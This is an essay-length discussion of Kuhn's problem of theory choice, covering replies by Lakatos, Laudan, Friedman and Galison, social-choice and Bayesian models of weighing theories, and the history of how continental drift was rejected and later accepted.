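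In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn argued that definitions play almost no part in learning scientific language. Students learn the Newtonian use of "force" from varied examples, together with the laws that govern them. They have to unlearn the idea that a thrown stone is a forced motion and a falling stone is not, since Newton counted both as forced. Kuhn recalled that a lecture demonstration, in which a block of ice slid on a sheet of glass, helped him do this. If he was right, a judge has to work through problems in a new framework to become competent in it, because reading a glossary is not enough.

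People who use a vocabulary in the same way may have learned it differently. One student learns what "mass" means through Newton's second law, that force is mass times acceleration, and later learns the law of gravity as a discovery about the world. Another starts with the law of gravity and learns the second law as the discovery. The two will agree until an observation conflicts with the laws' predictions, such as a discrepancy in the moon's orbit. Then the first student will feel free to revise only the law of gravity, and the other only the second law. Kuhn simplified the example, since most students learn by several routes, but it shows how a judge can mistake a revisable law for part of what the words mean.

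A judge must also learn the language before weighing the evidence. In 1990 Kuhn divided the evaluation of a statement into two steps. The judge first asks whether the statement can be true or false at all, which depends on the vocabulary in use, and then whether the evidence supports it. A judge who interprets the statement in the wrong vocabulary may dismiss it at the first step, as many people did with the claim that the earth moves. The judge may also test a different statement expressed in the same words, and strong evidence for one statement does not necessarily support the other.

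This answers Putnam, because a historian who has learned Galileo's language can teach it to modern readers, and most of a long description of Galileo's ideas does that. Putnam could reply that English has then grown to include Galileo's concepts, so translation is possible. The remaining dispute is mostly about what "translation" means. On either view, readers have to learn Galileo's concepts before they can follow him.

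The answer to Davidson is less complete. Kuhn had a test for distinguishing a change of concepts from a change of belief. The concepts differ if nobody can add the new kind to the old vocabulary without breaking the no-overlap principle. But to apply the test, we need to know which things the other side counts as planets, and learning this requires interpreting what they say with the charity Davidson described. Kuhn avoided the worst of the problem by accepting that interpretation starts from broad agreement.

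That was a considerable concession. In 1990 Kuhn wrote that the vocabularies on either side of a revolution must "overlap in major ways", because otherwise nobody could learn the new one, and a community could not evaluate a theory that required it. In 1983, in a passage that McDowell quotes, he had said that the terms whose meanings survive are enough for "comparisons relevant to theory choice". Differences of meaning therefore no longer support the claim that rival paradigms lack shared standards, though they still support a more modest worry that a judge who has not learned the new vocabulary will judge badly at the time and may not notice. Learning it would not settle the choice by itself, since an astronomer in 1550 who knew both vocabularies would still have had to choose between Ptolemy's consistency and Copernicus's simplicity.

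### Novel predictions as a shared test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard that supporters of any paradigm could apply. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) contains both his proposal and Kuhn's reply to his critics. Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories built around a hard core of assumptions that their supporters refuse to give up. The core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravitation. When a prediction fails, supporters adjust other assumptions, such as the number of planets or how air bends light.

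Lakatos accepted such adjustments if they were productive. He called a programme progressive while its changes led to novel predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained away failures. At first he counted a prediction as novel only if nobody had known the fact beforehand. His colleague Elie Zahar suggested in 1973 that known facts should count too if they played no part in building the theory, and Lakatos agreed. By that definition, general relativity made a novel prediction about the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, even though astronomers had measured it decades earlier.

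One of his examples was Halley's comet. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A follower of Descartes who considered attraction across empty space absurd could still see the comet.

Such cases refute the claim that rival paradigms share no standards. To refute the claim that shared standards leave the choice open, Lakatos also had to show that novel predictions outrank scientists' other values. Kuhn included novel predictions under fruitfulness, which was only one of his five criteria. A Cartesian could admit that the comet had returned on time and still demand to know what pushes it. Lakatos supported his ranking with history that he deliberately told as it should have happened, noting the real events in footnotes. Kuhn called the result "philosophy fabricating examples" and objected that history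 written this way could never count against the philosophy that shaped it.

Lakatos acknowledged that the verdict comes late. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but better purification did not remove the fraction. In 1860, after years of careful measurement, the Belgian chemist Jean Stas called the idea an illusion. In the twentieth century physicists found that about three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass close to 35 and the rest have a mass close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Stas had measured correctly and had reasonable grounds for his conclusion, but Prout's idea still contained an important truth.

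Because programmes can recover like this, Lakatos would not call scientists irrational for staying with a degenerating one, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. Kuhn replied that Lakatos had to supply criteria that scientists could use at the time. Feyerabend asked why, if it is reasonable to wait, it is not reasonable to wait a little longer. In 1971 Lakatos answered that journal editors should refuse papers from people who persist with a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Judges could apply this rule, but it would have cut off support for Prout's idea in its worst years. Lakatos explained well how scientists eventually agree, much as Bayesian reasoners who start far apart can converge given enough shared evidence, but he did not show that scientists judge well before a programme's predictions are tested.

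### Theories, methods and aims change separately

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought Kuhn was wrong to treat a paradigm as a package that scientists accept or reject whole. In *Science and Values* (1984), he separated a community's theories from its methods for testing them and from its aims. He argued that usually only one of these changes at a time. Scientists might adopt a new theory because it does better by their existing methods, then revise their methods in light of it, and later give up an aim that the methods cannot achieve. At each step they could judge the part in dispute by the parts they still shared, even though a historian who compares only the beginning and the end would see that everything had changed.

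In drug trials, new beliefs about people led to new methods, while the aim of finding out which drugs work stayed the same. Doctors learned that patients often feel better merely because they believe they are being treated, so researchers began giving some patients dummy pills for comparison. Researchers then learned that doctors' expectations also affect the results, so they stopped telling doctors who had received which pill.

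Laudan's main historical example was a change of both methods and aims. In the eighteenth century most scientists professed to accept only what they could infer from observation, and they distrusted hypotheses about things nobody could see. Yet some of their most successful theories were about invisible fluids and particles. A few, such as David Hartley and Georges-Louis Le Sage, openly defended such hypotheses and argued that their consequences could confirm them. By the 1830s leading writers on scientific method had accepted this view. They changed their standard because they had seen that the old one would exclude theories they already had good reason to accept, so the change was not simply a conversion.

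Kuhn's own account of gravity fits this pattern fairly well. Physicists on the Continent could see that Newton's predictions were good by their existing standard of accuracy, without first giving up the demand for a mechanical cause.

John Worrall objected in "The Value of a Fixed Methodology" (1988) that if every standard can change, nobody can say that the later standards are better, only that people now prefer them. He thought drug researchers had kept the same principle, that a test must rule out plausible rival explanations, and applied it to new information about patients and doctors. Laudan could accept this description of the trials without giving up his reply to Kuhn, because a permanent principle would give the two sides even more common ground. Worrall's objection is more serious for the eighteenth-century example, because there a critic can say that scientists relaxed their standard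 to suit theories they liked.

Laudan's model rebuts the claim that rival paradigms have no shared standards, wherever the changes really do come separately. He also argued that shared rules can show one of two existing rivals to be better even if they could not single out the best of all possible theories. This narrows the range of cases in which shared standards leave the choice open, but Copernicus and Ptolemy remain a good example of one. (With Rachel Laudan he later added that scientists with different standards will agree once one theory is best by all of them.)

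The model offers more help than Lakatos did in judging work well at the time it appears, because a judge needs only the common ground that exists at the current step. But a community may take decades over these steps. Someone who receives a finished work whose theory, methods and aims are all new has no earlier step to judge it from, unless the author can break the work into smaller changes and defend each one.

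### Making a new framework intelligible from the old one

Michael Friedman, a philosopher of physics, tried to show how an author can do this. In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) he accepted much of what Kuhn had said about concepts. He argued that some principles of a physical theory must be in place before its other claims can be tested or even stated. A physicist who knew only Euclid's geometry could not have considered whether gravity is a curvature of space and time, because neither the mathematics nor the idea existed. Friedman asked how such a physicist could have reasonable grounds to take the new framework seriously before accepting it.

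His main example was Einstein's route to general relativity, which started from things that physicists already believed:

1. Experiments had failed to detect any effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light. Einstein made this a basic principle and redefined what it means for distant events to be simultaneous. One consequence is that a moving rod is shorter in the direction of its motion.
2. Physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall at the same rate. Someone in a small closed box therefore cannot tell whether the box is resting in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space.
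3. On a rapidly spinning disc, measuring rods laid along the rim shrink, while rods laid along the diameter do not. More rods fit around the rim, so anyone who measures the disc this way finds that the circumference divided by the diameter is greater than π. If the rim moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the rods there shrink to 80 per cent of their length and the ratio is π/0.8, or about 3.93.
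4. Since the effects of acceleration are like those of gravity, gravity too should alter the geometry that rods measure.

Physicists could see why someone would ask whether geometry depends on experience, because Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré had already debated it. Friedman thought such philosophical debates help scientists move between frameworks when neither framework's rules can settle the choice between them.

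Of these replies, Friedman's offers the most to someone judging a new framework at the time, because it describes how they can come to understand the framework, and see reasons to test it, without first converting to it. This undermines the claim that rivals have no shared basis for judgement. It does not prove that the new theory is correct. Physicists still needed evidence, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919, and Friedman's account leaves open how to weigh such evidence and how long it will take to arrive. The account also depends on someone having explained how to get from the old framework to the new one. Einstein did this for physicists with a suitable education, and Friedman's best cases come from mathematical physics, where authors often state their principles explicitly.

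### Working together without a common language

The historian of physics Peter Galison doubted that scientists need even that much shared understanding. In *Image and Logic* (1997) he described physics as made up of communities of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, whose traditions change at different times. When theorists replace their framework, experimenters may keep using the same instruments and skills, so all of physics seldom changes at once.

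Galison compared the places where these groups meet to trading zones. Peoples who trade can agree on an exchange while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and they often develop a simplified language, a pidgin, for trading. Physicists and engineers who built radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War worked similarly. Kuhn had argued in 1990 that no common language can express everything two specialities know. Galison could accept this, because a pidgin only has to cover what the two groups do together.

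He applied the idea to mass, one of Kuhn's standard examples. In the early 1900s Max Abraham pictured the electron as a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought that a moving electron flattens, while Einstein derived how its mass behaves from principles about space and time that apply to all bodies. The three disagreed about what mass is, but each could calculate how much electric and magnetic fields should deflect fast electrons, and Walter Kaufmann could measure the deflection.

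This is good evidence that scientists in different frameworks can share a test, but sharing one did not ensure a correct verdict. Kaufmann's results, published in full in 1906, favoured Abraham over Lorentz and Einstein, whose theories predicted the same deflections. Lorentz wrote to Poincaré that he would have to abandon his theory. Einstein kept his, partly because he thought Abraham's assumptions were unlikely to be right when they were not part of a broader theory. In 1908 Alfred Bucherer's measurements favoured Lorentz and Einstein instead.

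## What formal models say about weighing rival theories

Einstein gave a lot of weight to a theory's breadth when he kept his own theory despite Kaufmann's results. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how scientists who weigh the same criteria differently can reach opposite conclusions without making an error.

### Two judges who agree on the scores

Suppose two scientists give an old and a new theory the same scores out of 10 on three of Kuhn's criteria. Each scientist multiplies each score by the weight they give that criterion, then adds the results to get a total for each theory.

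| | Accuracy | Scope | Fruitfulness | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| New theory | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The first scientist prefers the old theory and the second prefers the new one. Neither has made a mistake, so they would still disagree after checking each other's calculations. If a judge gives some weight to accuracy and splits the rest equally between scope and fruitfulness, the old theory wins only if accuracy gets more than two thirds of the total.

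New evidence can end the disagreement even if both scientists keep their weights. If better measurements raise the new theory's accuracy from 6 to 9, it beats the old theory on all three criteria, so it wins whatever the weights are. A theory that is better than its rivals by every standard in use is said to have dominance. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that dominance explains how scientists with different priorities can come to agree. One of its examples is Newton's physics, which it says was better than Cartesian physics in every respect. That example is doubtful. Dominance can settle a dispute only among people who agree on the standards, and Newton's critics on the Continent thought his theory failed an important one because it gave no mechanical cause for gravity.

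The same paper raises a problem for the idea that the better theory eventually wins because arguments for it accumulate. Theories gain arguments when people work on them, so a rival that everyone abandoned might have gained just as much support if people had kept working on it.

Adding up scores also assumes that accuracy and scope can be measured on a common scale, although nobody has a unit for either. Scientists can often say which of two theories is simpler, but not by how much.

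### Treating criteria as voters

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asked what scientists can do if they have only rankings. He pointed out that combining the rankings of several criteria is formally the same problem as combining the rankings of several voters. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow had studied which procedures can turn people's preferences into one collective ordering from better to worse (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

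Majority voting seems an obvious choice, but it can fail with as few as three theories and three criteria:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Scope | B | C | A |
| Simplicity | C | A | B |

Suppose theory A beats B on accuracy and simplicity, B beats C on accuracy and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity. Each theory then loses to another on two of the three criteria, so majority rule cannot identify a best theory.

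Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. Applied to theories, his four conditions on an acceptable rule are:

- The rule produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings by the criteria.
- If one theory is better than another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher.
- The order in which the rule puts two theories depends only on how they compare with each other on each criterion, and not on how a third theory does.
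- No single criterion decides every comparison in which it favours one of the theories.

If there are at least three theories, no rule that uses only rankings meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, with theory A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

Another familiar rule gives a theory two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose that three of Kuhn's five criteria rank the theories A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the last two criteria ranked them B, A, C instead, A would win with 8 points to B's 7. The order of A and B in the result changes even though their order on each criterion stays the same, so this rule breaks the third condition.

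Some philosophers would give up the fourth condition and let accuracy decide, using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain measurement errors. A curve that wiggles enough to pass through every point fits both the errors and the underlying pattern, so it often predicts new data worse than a smoother curve.

If Arrow's theorem applies to science, there is no acceptable rule for choosing between theories, whereas Kuhn thought there were too many, each with its own weights, and no neutral way to choose between them. One could respond to Kuhn's problem by looking for further conditions to narrow down the rules, or by accepting that reasonable scientists can differ, but neither response would solve the problem Arrow's theorem raises.

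The theorem does not apply when there are only two theories, since majority voting then meets all four conditions. Okasha points out that Kuhn's own examples usually have two rivals, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But scientists often have to choose among more. For example, if two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Even astronomers around 1600 had to consider Tycho Brahe's system as well as those of Ptolemy and Copernicus.

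### Whether the theorem applies to science

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejected the first condition because a theory's simplicity is fixed, unlike a voter's opinion of a candidate. If Copernicus's system needs fewer circles than Ptolemy's, no discovery about the planets will reverse that order. Some combinations of rankings can therefore never occur, so a rule does not have to deal with them.

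Logic also restricts how theories can rank on accuracy. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best-fitting parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best-fitting line. Morreau built a small model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, accuracy and simplicity, to show how much such restrictions matter. Arrow's first condition would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model because there are only 511 possible sets of data.

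In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted that criteria such as simplicity are fixed in this way and that the first condition is therefore too strong. But he argued that the threat remained, because mathematicians had proved similar impossibility results for many smaller sets of combinations. Nobody in the debate had shown whether an acceptable rule exists when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary.

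Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, used an earlier theorem from economics to explain that such rules do exist. But they are not very attractive. Suppose simplicity puts three theories in the order S, M, L. One permissible rule always ranks S first and lets accuracy decide between M and L. It meets Arrow's other three conditions, since neither criterion decides everything, but it chooses S however badly S fits the data. Nguyen proved that every permissible rule has a similar defect: for any three theories, either simplicity alone decides at least one pair, or some other criterion alone decides all three. Morreau was therefore right that Arrow's original theorem does not apply, but a judge who has only rankings still cannot balance the criteria properly.

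Morreau found another limit, which applies to judges who treat all pairs of theories alike. If theory A is more accurate but less simple than B, and C compares with D in the same way, such a judge can prefer A to B only if they also prefer C to D. Morreau proved that if the theories are varied enough, any rule of this kind that respects unanimity lets one criterion decide everything. He left open whether theories in real science are that varied. He also thought that judges need not treat all pairs alike, since simplicity may matter more in physics than in ecology.

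Nguyen and a colleague also based a reply on Kuhn's point that the criteria are ambiguous. If majority voting produces a circle, a scientist can reconsider what "simplicity" means and perhaps swap two neighbouring theories in that ranking. With three theories and three criteria, one such swap is always enough to break the circle. With five theories and three criteria, about 88 per cent of the possible combinations either have no circle or lose it after one swap. Swapping up to two pairs on each of two criteria breaks the circle in all the remaining combinations.

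However, different reversals produce different winners. In the table above, A comes first if the scientist reverses C and A on scope, B if they reverse A and B on accuracy, and C if they reverse B and C on accuracy. The reply makes a rational choice possible, but it leaves the scientist free to choose any of the three theories, which is close to what Kuhn said.

Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more careful account of what scientific rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. For example, if rationality only requires scientists to rule out some theories, they do not need a complete ranking of the rest.

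### Using scores or grades instead of rankings

Okasha's own solution was to give the rule more information. He took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who had shown that Arrow's result depends on using only the order of preference. The judge needs to know how much better one theory is than another on each criterion, and also how gains on one criterion compare with losses on another. Sometimes percentages are enough for this comparison, as when a theory gains 15 per cent in accuracy and loses 10 per cent in scope.

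Statisticians already use rules of this kind, such as the Akaike criterion, which scores a curve by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola has three. If the logarithms are −20 for the line and −19.5 for the parabola, the scores are −22 and −22.5, so the line scores higher. If the parabola's logarithm is −17, its score is −20, and the parabola scores higher. In both cases the parabola fits better and the line is simpler, so a rule that used only rankings would have to favor the same curve both times.

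Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objected that scientists seldom have such numbers. In the 1940s, for example, biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Okasha replied that he had claimed only that the solution works in some cases. He had also conceded in 2011 that scientists may have only rankings for the large choices that interested Kuhn. They therefore disagree little, and Stegenga is probably right about most choices between paradigms.

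When judges can use comparable scores, Kuhn's problem returns, because many rules then meet Arrow's conditions, including weighted totals with any positive weights. Statisticians have arguments for the Akaike criterion in particular, but those arguments are about fitting curves to noisy data, and there are no similar arguments for how to weigh scope against consistency.

Grades are a compromise between rankings and scores. Wulf Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich had already proposed a shared vocabulary of verdicts in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*. In the working paper *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) suggests having scientists grade each theory on each criterion with words such as "very good", "good" and "fair". The grades are then combined by Majority Judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking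 wines and political candidates. A theory's overall grade is its median grade. If two theories tie, the judge compares the grades on either side of the median and prefers the theory whose grades are higher or closer together.

Boyer-Kassem applies this to an astronomer around 1600. Ptolemy's system gets "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity, while Copernicus's gets "good", "bad" and "very good". Both have a middle grade of "good". Ptolemy's system wins the tie because its grades are closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus's system wins.

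Infinitely many rules for combining grades meet Boyer-Kassem's main conditions, which include counterparts of most of Arrow's. Only Majority Judgment also meets a further condition that limits how far a mistaken grade can affect certain comparisons. But people who all adopt this method can still disagree about grades and weights, so it doesn't settle the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. The method also assumes that "good" means the same for accuracy as for simplicity, and Stegenga doubted that scientists could make this kind of comparison. Its tie-breaking rule can also count against a new framework that, like Copernicus's, is excellent in some respects and poor in others.

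A scientific community also has to combine its members' grades. It can work out each scientist's overall grade for a theory and then combine those across scientists, or it can first work out the community's grade on each criterion. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists and three criteria in which the two procedures choose different theories from the same grades. He recommends the first as the default because it works even if scientists understand the criteria differently. A funding agency that defines its criteria for all reviewers could use the second, which has the advantage of letting the group state reasons for its choice.

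### How evidence can bring judges together

The models discussed so far describe a choice at one moment, while Bayesian models describe how a judge's opinion should change as evidence comes in. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) recalls that Kuhn's book shocked him so much on first reading that he put it down unfinished, but he later came to think that statistical inference could shed light on changes of theory.

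A Bayesian judge starts with a prior, which is the probability they give a theory before seeing the evidence. They also need likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence if each theory is true. When there are two theories, the calculation is easiest with odds:

odds on the new theory after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood on the new theory ÷ likelihood on the old theory)

Suppose a sceptic gives the new theory a prior probability of 0.01 and a more sympathetic judge gives it 0.2. Both then see a result they consider 50 times likelier if the new theory is true. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 0.34, so the sceptic still thinks the theory is probably false. The other judge's odds rise from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 0.93, so that judge thinks it is very probably true. After a second, independent result of the same strength, their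 probabilities are about 0.96 and 0.998, so both accept the theory.

This makes precise the claim that shared standards settle a choice between theories, but only late. How late depends more on the strength of the evidence than on how sceptical the judges are. A judge who initially gives the new theory a one-in-a-million chance needs only four results of that strength to consider it more likely than not. But if each result is only twice as likely under the new theory as under the old, even the judge who starts at 0.01 needs seven. Where experiments take years, such judges could reasonably disagree for much of their careers.

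Salmon also argued in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that the model could include Kuhn's criteria, since judgements about whether a theory is simple, or fits with other accepted theories, can enter through its prior. Two scientists can then disagree at first and still come to agree as evidence accumulates. Stegenga objects that someone still has to combine the criteria into a single prior, which raises Arrow's problem again. This is a good objection to the claim that there is a correct prior. It matters less for long-run agreement, because enough evidence can outweigh almost any prior.

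A prior of zero is an exception, since multiplying zero by 50 gives zero. Mathematicians have proved that Bayesian judges will almost certainly come to agree if, roughly, they agree on the likelihoods and none of them rules out what another considers possible. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman pointed out that these theorems concern what happens as evidence grows without limit. They do not establish in general how long agreement will take.

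### Disputed likelihoods and unfamiliar theories

Judges from different paradigms may disagree on the likelihoods. Suppose two chemists both give a theory a prior of 0.2. One considers a result 50 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, while the other considers it half as likely. After seeing the result, the first gives the theory a probability of about 0.93 and the second about 0.11. After a second such result, the figures are about 0.998 and 0.06. Both chemists apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet their disagreement grows with each result.

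Proust and Berthollet's dispute about salt water was of this kind. They agreed about the measurements but not about what the theory of fixed proportions predicted. Likelihoods can also be hard to fix when supporters of the old theory can adjust their other assumptions. This is because a theory that fits an awkward result only after such an adjustment did not make that result likely beforehand.

Bayesian models also have difficulty with facts that scientists already know. Most physicists counted the turning of Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, although astronomers had measured it long before. But a judge who is already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1, so applying Bayes's rule to it doesn't change the theory's probability. To count the fact in the theory's favour, the judge has to imagine not having known it and estimate how surprising it would then have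 been. This matters for new paradigms because much of their early support comes from explaining familiar facts.

These models are most limited when a judge has never thought of the new theory. Suppose a physicist gives an old theory a probability of 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for theories nobody has thought of. When evidence arrives, the physicist cannot say how likely that evidence would be if one of those unknown theories were true, because nobody knows what it would predict. Salmon proposed comparing only the theories that people have put forward. This removes the unknown theories from the calculation, so the judge learns how much better one proposed theory is than another, but not how probable either is.

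This helps once someone has proposed the new theory, but the physicist still has to decide how much of the 0.05 to give it, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine that amount. If the physicist gives it 0.04, a result that is 50 times more likely on the new theory makes that theory about twice as probable as the old one. If it gets 0.0001, the same result leaves the old theory about 190 times as probable as the new one. Earman accepted that scientists who take up a new theory in a revolution do more than apply Bayes's rule to their earlier opinions. They have to redistribute their probabilities, and they do it by arguing about which ideas are plausible, much as Kuhn described in his writing on persuasion.

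## How continental drift was rejected and then accepted

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved thousands of kilometres apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, Americans most firmly. Then, within about a year in 1966 and 1967, most earth scientists accepted that continents move. Wegener was right that they move but wrong about how, so only some of his critics' objections were sound.

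### What Wegener set out to explain

Most nineteenth-century geologists believed the earth was shrinking as it cooled. The Austrian Eduard Suess compared it to a drying apple with a wrinkling skin. He thought parts of the crust had collapsed to form ocean floors, and that later collapses had turned land into sea and sea floor into land. He argued that rocks in India, Africa and South America contain similar fossils because land had once connected these places. In the United States, James Dwight Dana held that continents and oceans had always been in the same places and that mountains rose where the two met.

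By the early twentieth century, three findings had undermined the theory of a shrinking earth, as the historian of science Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. Geologists who mapped the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the layers of rock by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain. Physicists discovered that radioactive elements heat the earth from inside. Gravity measurements indicated that mountains have unusually little mass beneath them because they float on denser material, a condition called isostasy. A floating continent cannot sink to become an ocean floor, so Suess's lost land could not have existed in the form he imagined.

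Geologists therefore had fossils that seemed to require a land connection, and gravity measurements that ruled out the obvious one. Wegener's solution was that the continents themselves had once been next to each other. He called the original landmass Pangea and presented his evidence at length in a book in 1915:

- **Rocks.** The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and a long sequence of sediments in South Africa closely matches one in Brazil.
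- **Fossils.** The two continents shared many plants and animals until about the Cretaceous period, and far fewer afterwards. A textbook chapter, *The Discovery of Plate Tectonics*, gives the example of *Mesosaurus*, a reptile that lived about 300 million years ago and whose fossils occur only in Africa and South America.
- **Ancient climates.** Glaciers left debris in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia at a time when the northern hemisphere had a tropical climate. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached India. If they had lain together near the south pole, one ice cap would have been enough.

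### The debate of the 1920s

Wegener suggested that the continents plough through the ocean floor, driven by tides and by a slight force that pushes them away from the poles. Critics replied that these forces were much too weak. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys added that the ocean floor could not be as soft as Wegener assumed, because its hills and valleys, which are as high and deep as those on land, would flatten out. In his memoir *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics in earth sciences* (2013), Le Pichon, one of the scientists who built the modern theory, still considers that objection fatal to Wegener's model. Wegener also cited measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving, but they turned out to be wrong.

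Other scientists proposed better mechanisms. If continents float, the material beneath them must be able to give way, and Scandinavia's slow rise since its ice sheet melted suggests that it can. Scientists still disputed whether that material would also let continents move sideways, and what could push them. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat melts this layer from time to time, allowing even small forces to move the continents.

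The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer below the crust. Hot rock rises beneath the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways and sinks at the ocean deeps, carrying the continents with it as it spreads. Geophysicists objected that earthquake waves pass through the earth as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady push lasting millions of years.

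Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of drift, but American opposition did not weaken. In 1928 the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin complained that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered geologists a way to keep what they had learned. They proposed that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had occasionally risen between the continents and later sunk, so animals could have crossed without the continents moving. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but American geologists widely accepted the idea. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough survey of the evidence for drift, but it had little effect in North America.

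### Whether drift failed for lack of a mechanism

Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, disputes the usual textbook explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. Scientists debated several mechanisms in the 1920s and 1930s, and the one Holmes proposed is close to what geologists now believe. If a missing mechanism had been the main obstacle, his papers should have changed more minds.

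In 1981, the historian and philosopher of science Rachel Laudan thought the difficulty of finding a mechanism for continental drift in the 1920s was worse than textbooks admit, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a survey of the debate among philosophers. Any conceivable mechanism conflicted with the physics of a solid earth. But isostasy did too, and geologists accepted it because the evidence was overwhelming. In the 1960s they accepted plate tectonics, the modern theory of moving continents, when they could describe how the plates move but did not know what force moves them.

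James Gilluly's well-known textbook had at first rejected drift. Ruse (1981), in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?*, quotes Gilluly as saying that nobody had yet suggested a cause of plate motion that anyone else accepted, but he still thought the evidence for plates was about as strong as evidence in geology ever gets.

These arguments refute the claim that geologists would not accept a movement without a known cause. The mechanism still mattered, because Jeffreys objected that Wegener's cause was physically impossible, which is a more serious problem than having no cause at all. Ruse thinks geologists rejected drift for this reason. Jeffreys's objection was a good reason to reject Wegener's account of how continents move, but a poor reason to dismiss the evidence that they had moved, especially once Holmes had proposed a mechanism that did not need a soft ocean floor.

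### Three American commitments

Oreskes attributes the hostility in the United States to three beliefs American geologists already held about their science. One was that they should use the method of multiple working hypotheses, which Rollin Chamberlin's father, Thomas, had named. A good geologist was supposed to consider several explanations, weigh the observations against each, and avoid grand theories. Americans associated this method with democracy and free debate. To them, Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion and then collected evidence for it. They also found the ambitious scope of his theory autocratic, though geologists later praised plate tectonics for the same breadth.

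A geologist who followed the method strictly in 1925 would have kept drift as a possibility. Rachel Laudan pointed out that the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson worked on three rival theories at once around 1960: a contracting earth, an expanding earth, and an earth stirred by convection. The convection theory led him to some of the basic ideas of plate tectonics. Wegener's critics objected to how he argued, which had no bearing on whether the continents had moved.

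The next commitment concerned isostasy, which two British scientists had explained differently in the nineteenth century. John Henry Pratt thought mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense. George Airy thought the crust beneath them is thicker, just as a taller iceberg reaches deeper into the water.

Suppose a mountain range stands 3 km above a plain. In Pratt's model, all columns of rock have the same weight down to some fixed depth, say 100 km below the plain. The column under the mountains is 103 km tall, so its rock must be about 3 per cent less dense than the rock under the plain. In Airy's model, the crust has the same density everywhere. If that density is 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre and the material below has a density of 3.3, the mountains must have a root that extends 3 × 2.7 ÷ (3.3 − 2.7) = 13.5 km deeper than the crust under the plain.

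John Hayford and William Bowie, who measured the shape and gravity of the earth for the US government, used Pratt's model to predict the effects of isostasy across the country very accurately. Americans first took this as proof of isostasy, and later of Pratt's version in particular. But colliding continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it unevenly, which fits Airy's model but not Pratt's. Geologists who trusted Pratt's model therefore concluded that drift was wrong. This was a mistake, because the accuracy of Pratt's model counted against Airy's only if Airy's would have predicted worse.

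The last commitment was uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should explain the past by processes they can observe today. Many geologists believed it had made their field a science by keeping out miracles and biblical floods. Historical geologists relied on it when they inferred ancient climates from fossils, assuming that tropical animals had always lived at tropical latitudes. If continents moved and changed the ocean currents around them, a continent near the equator might not have had tropical animals. The present arrangement of land and sea would be just one of many, and a less reliable guide to the past.

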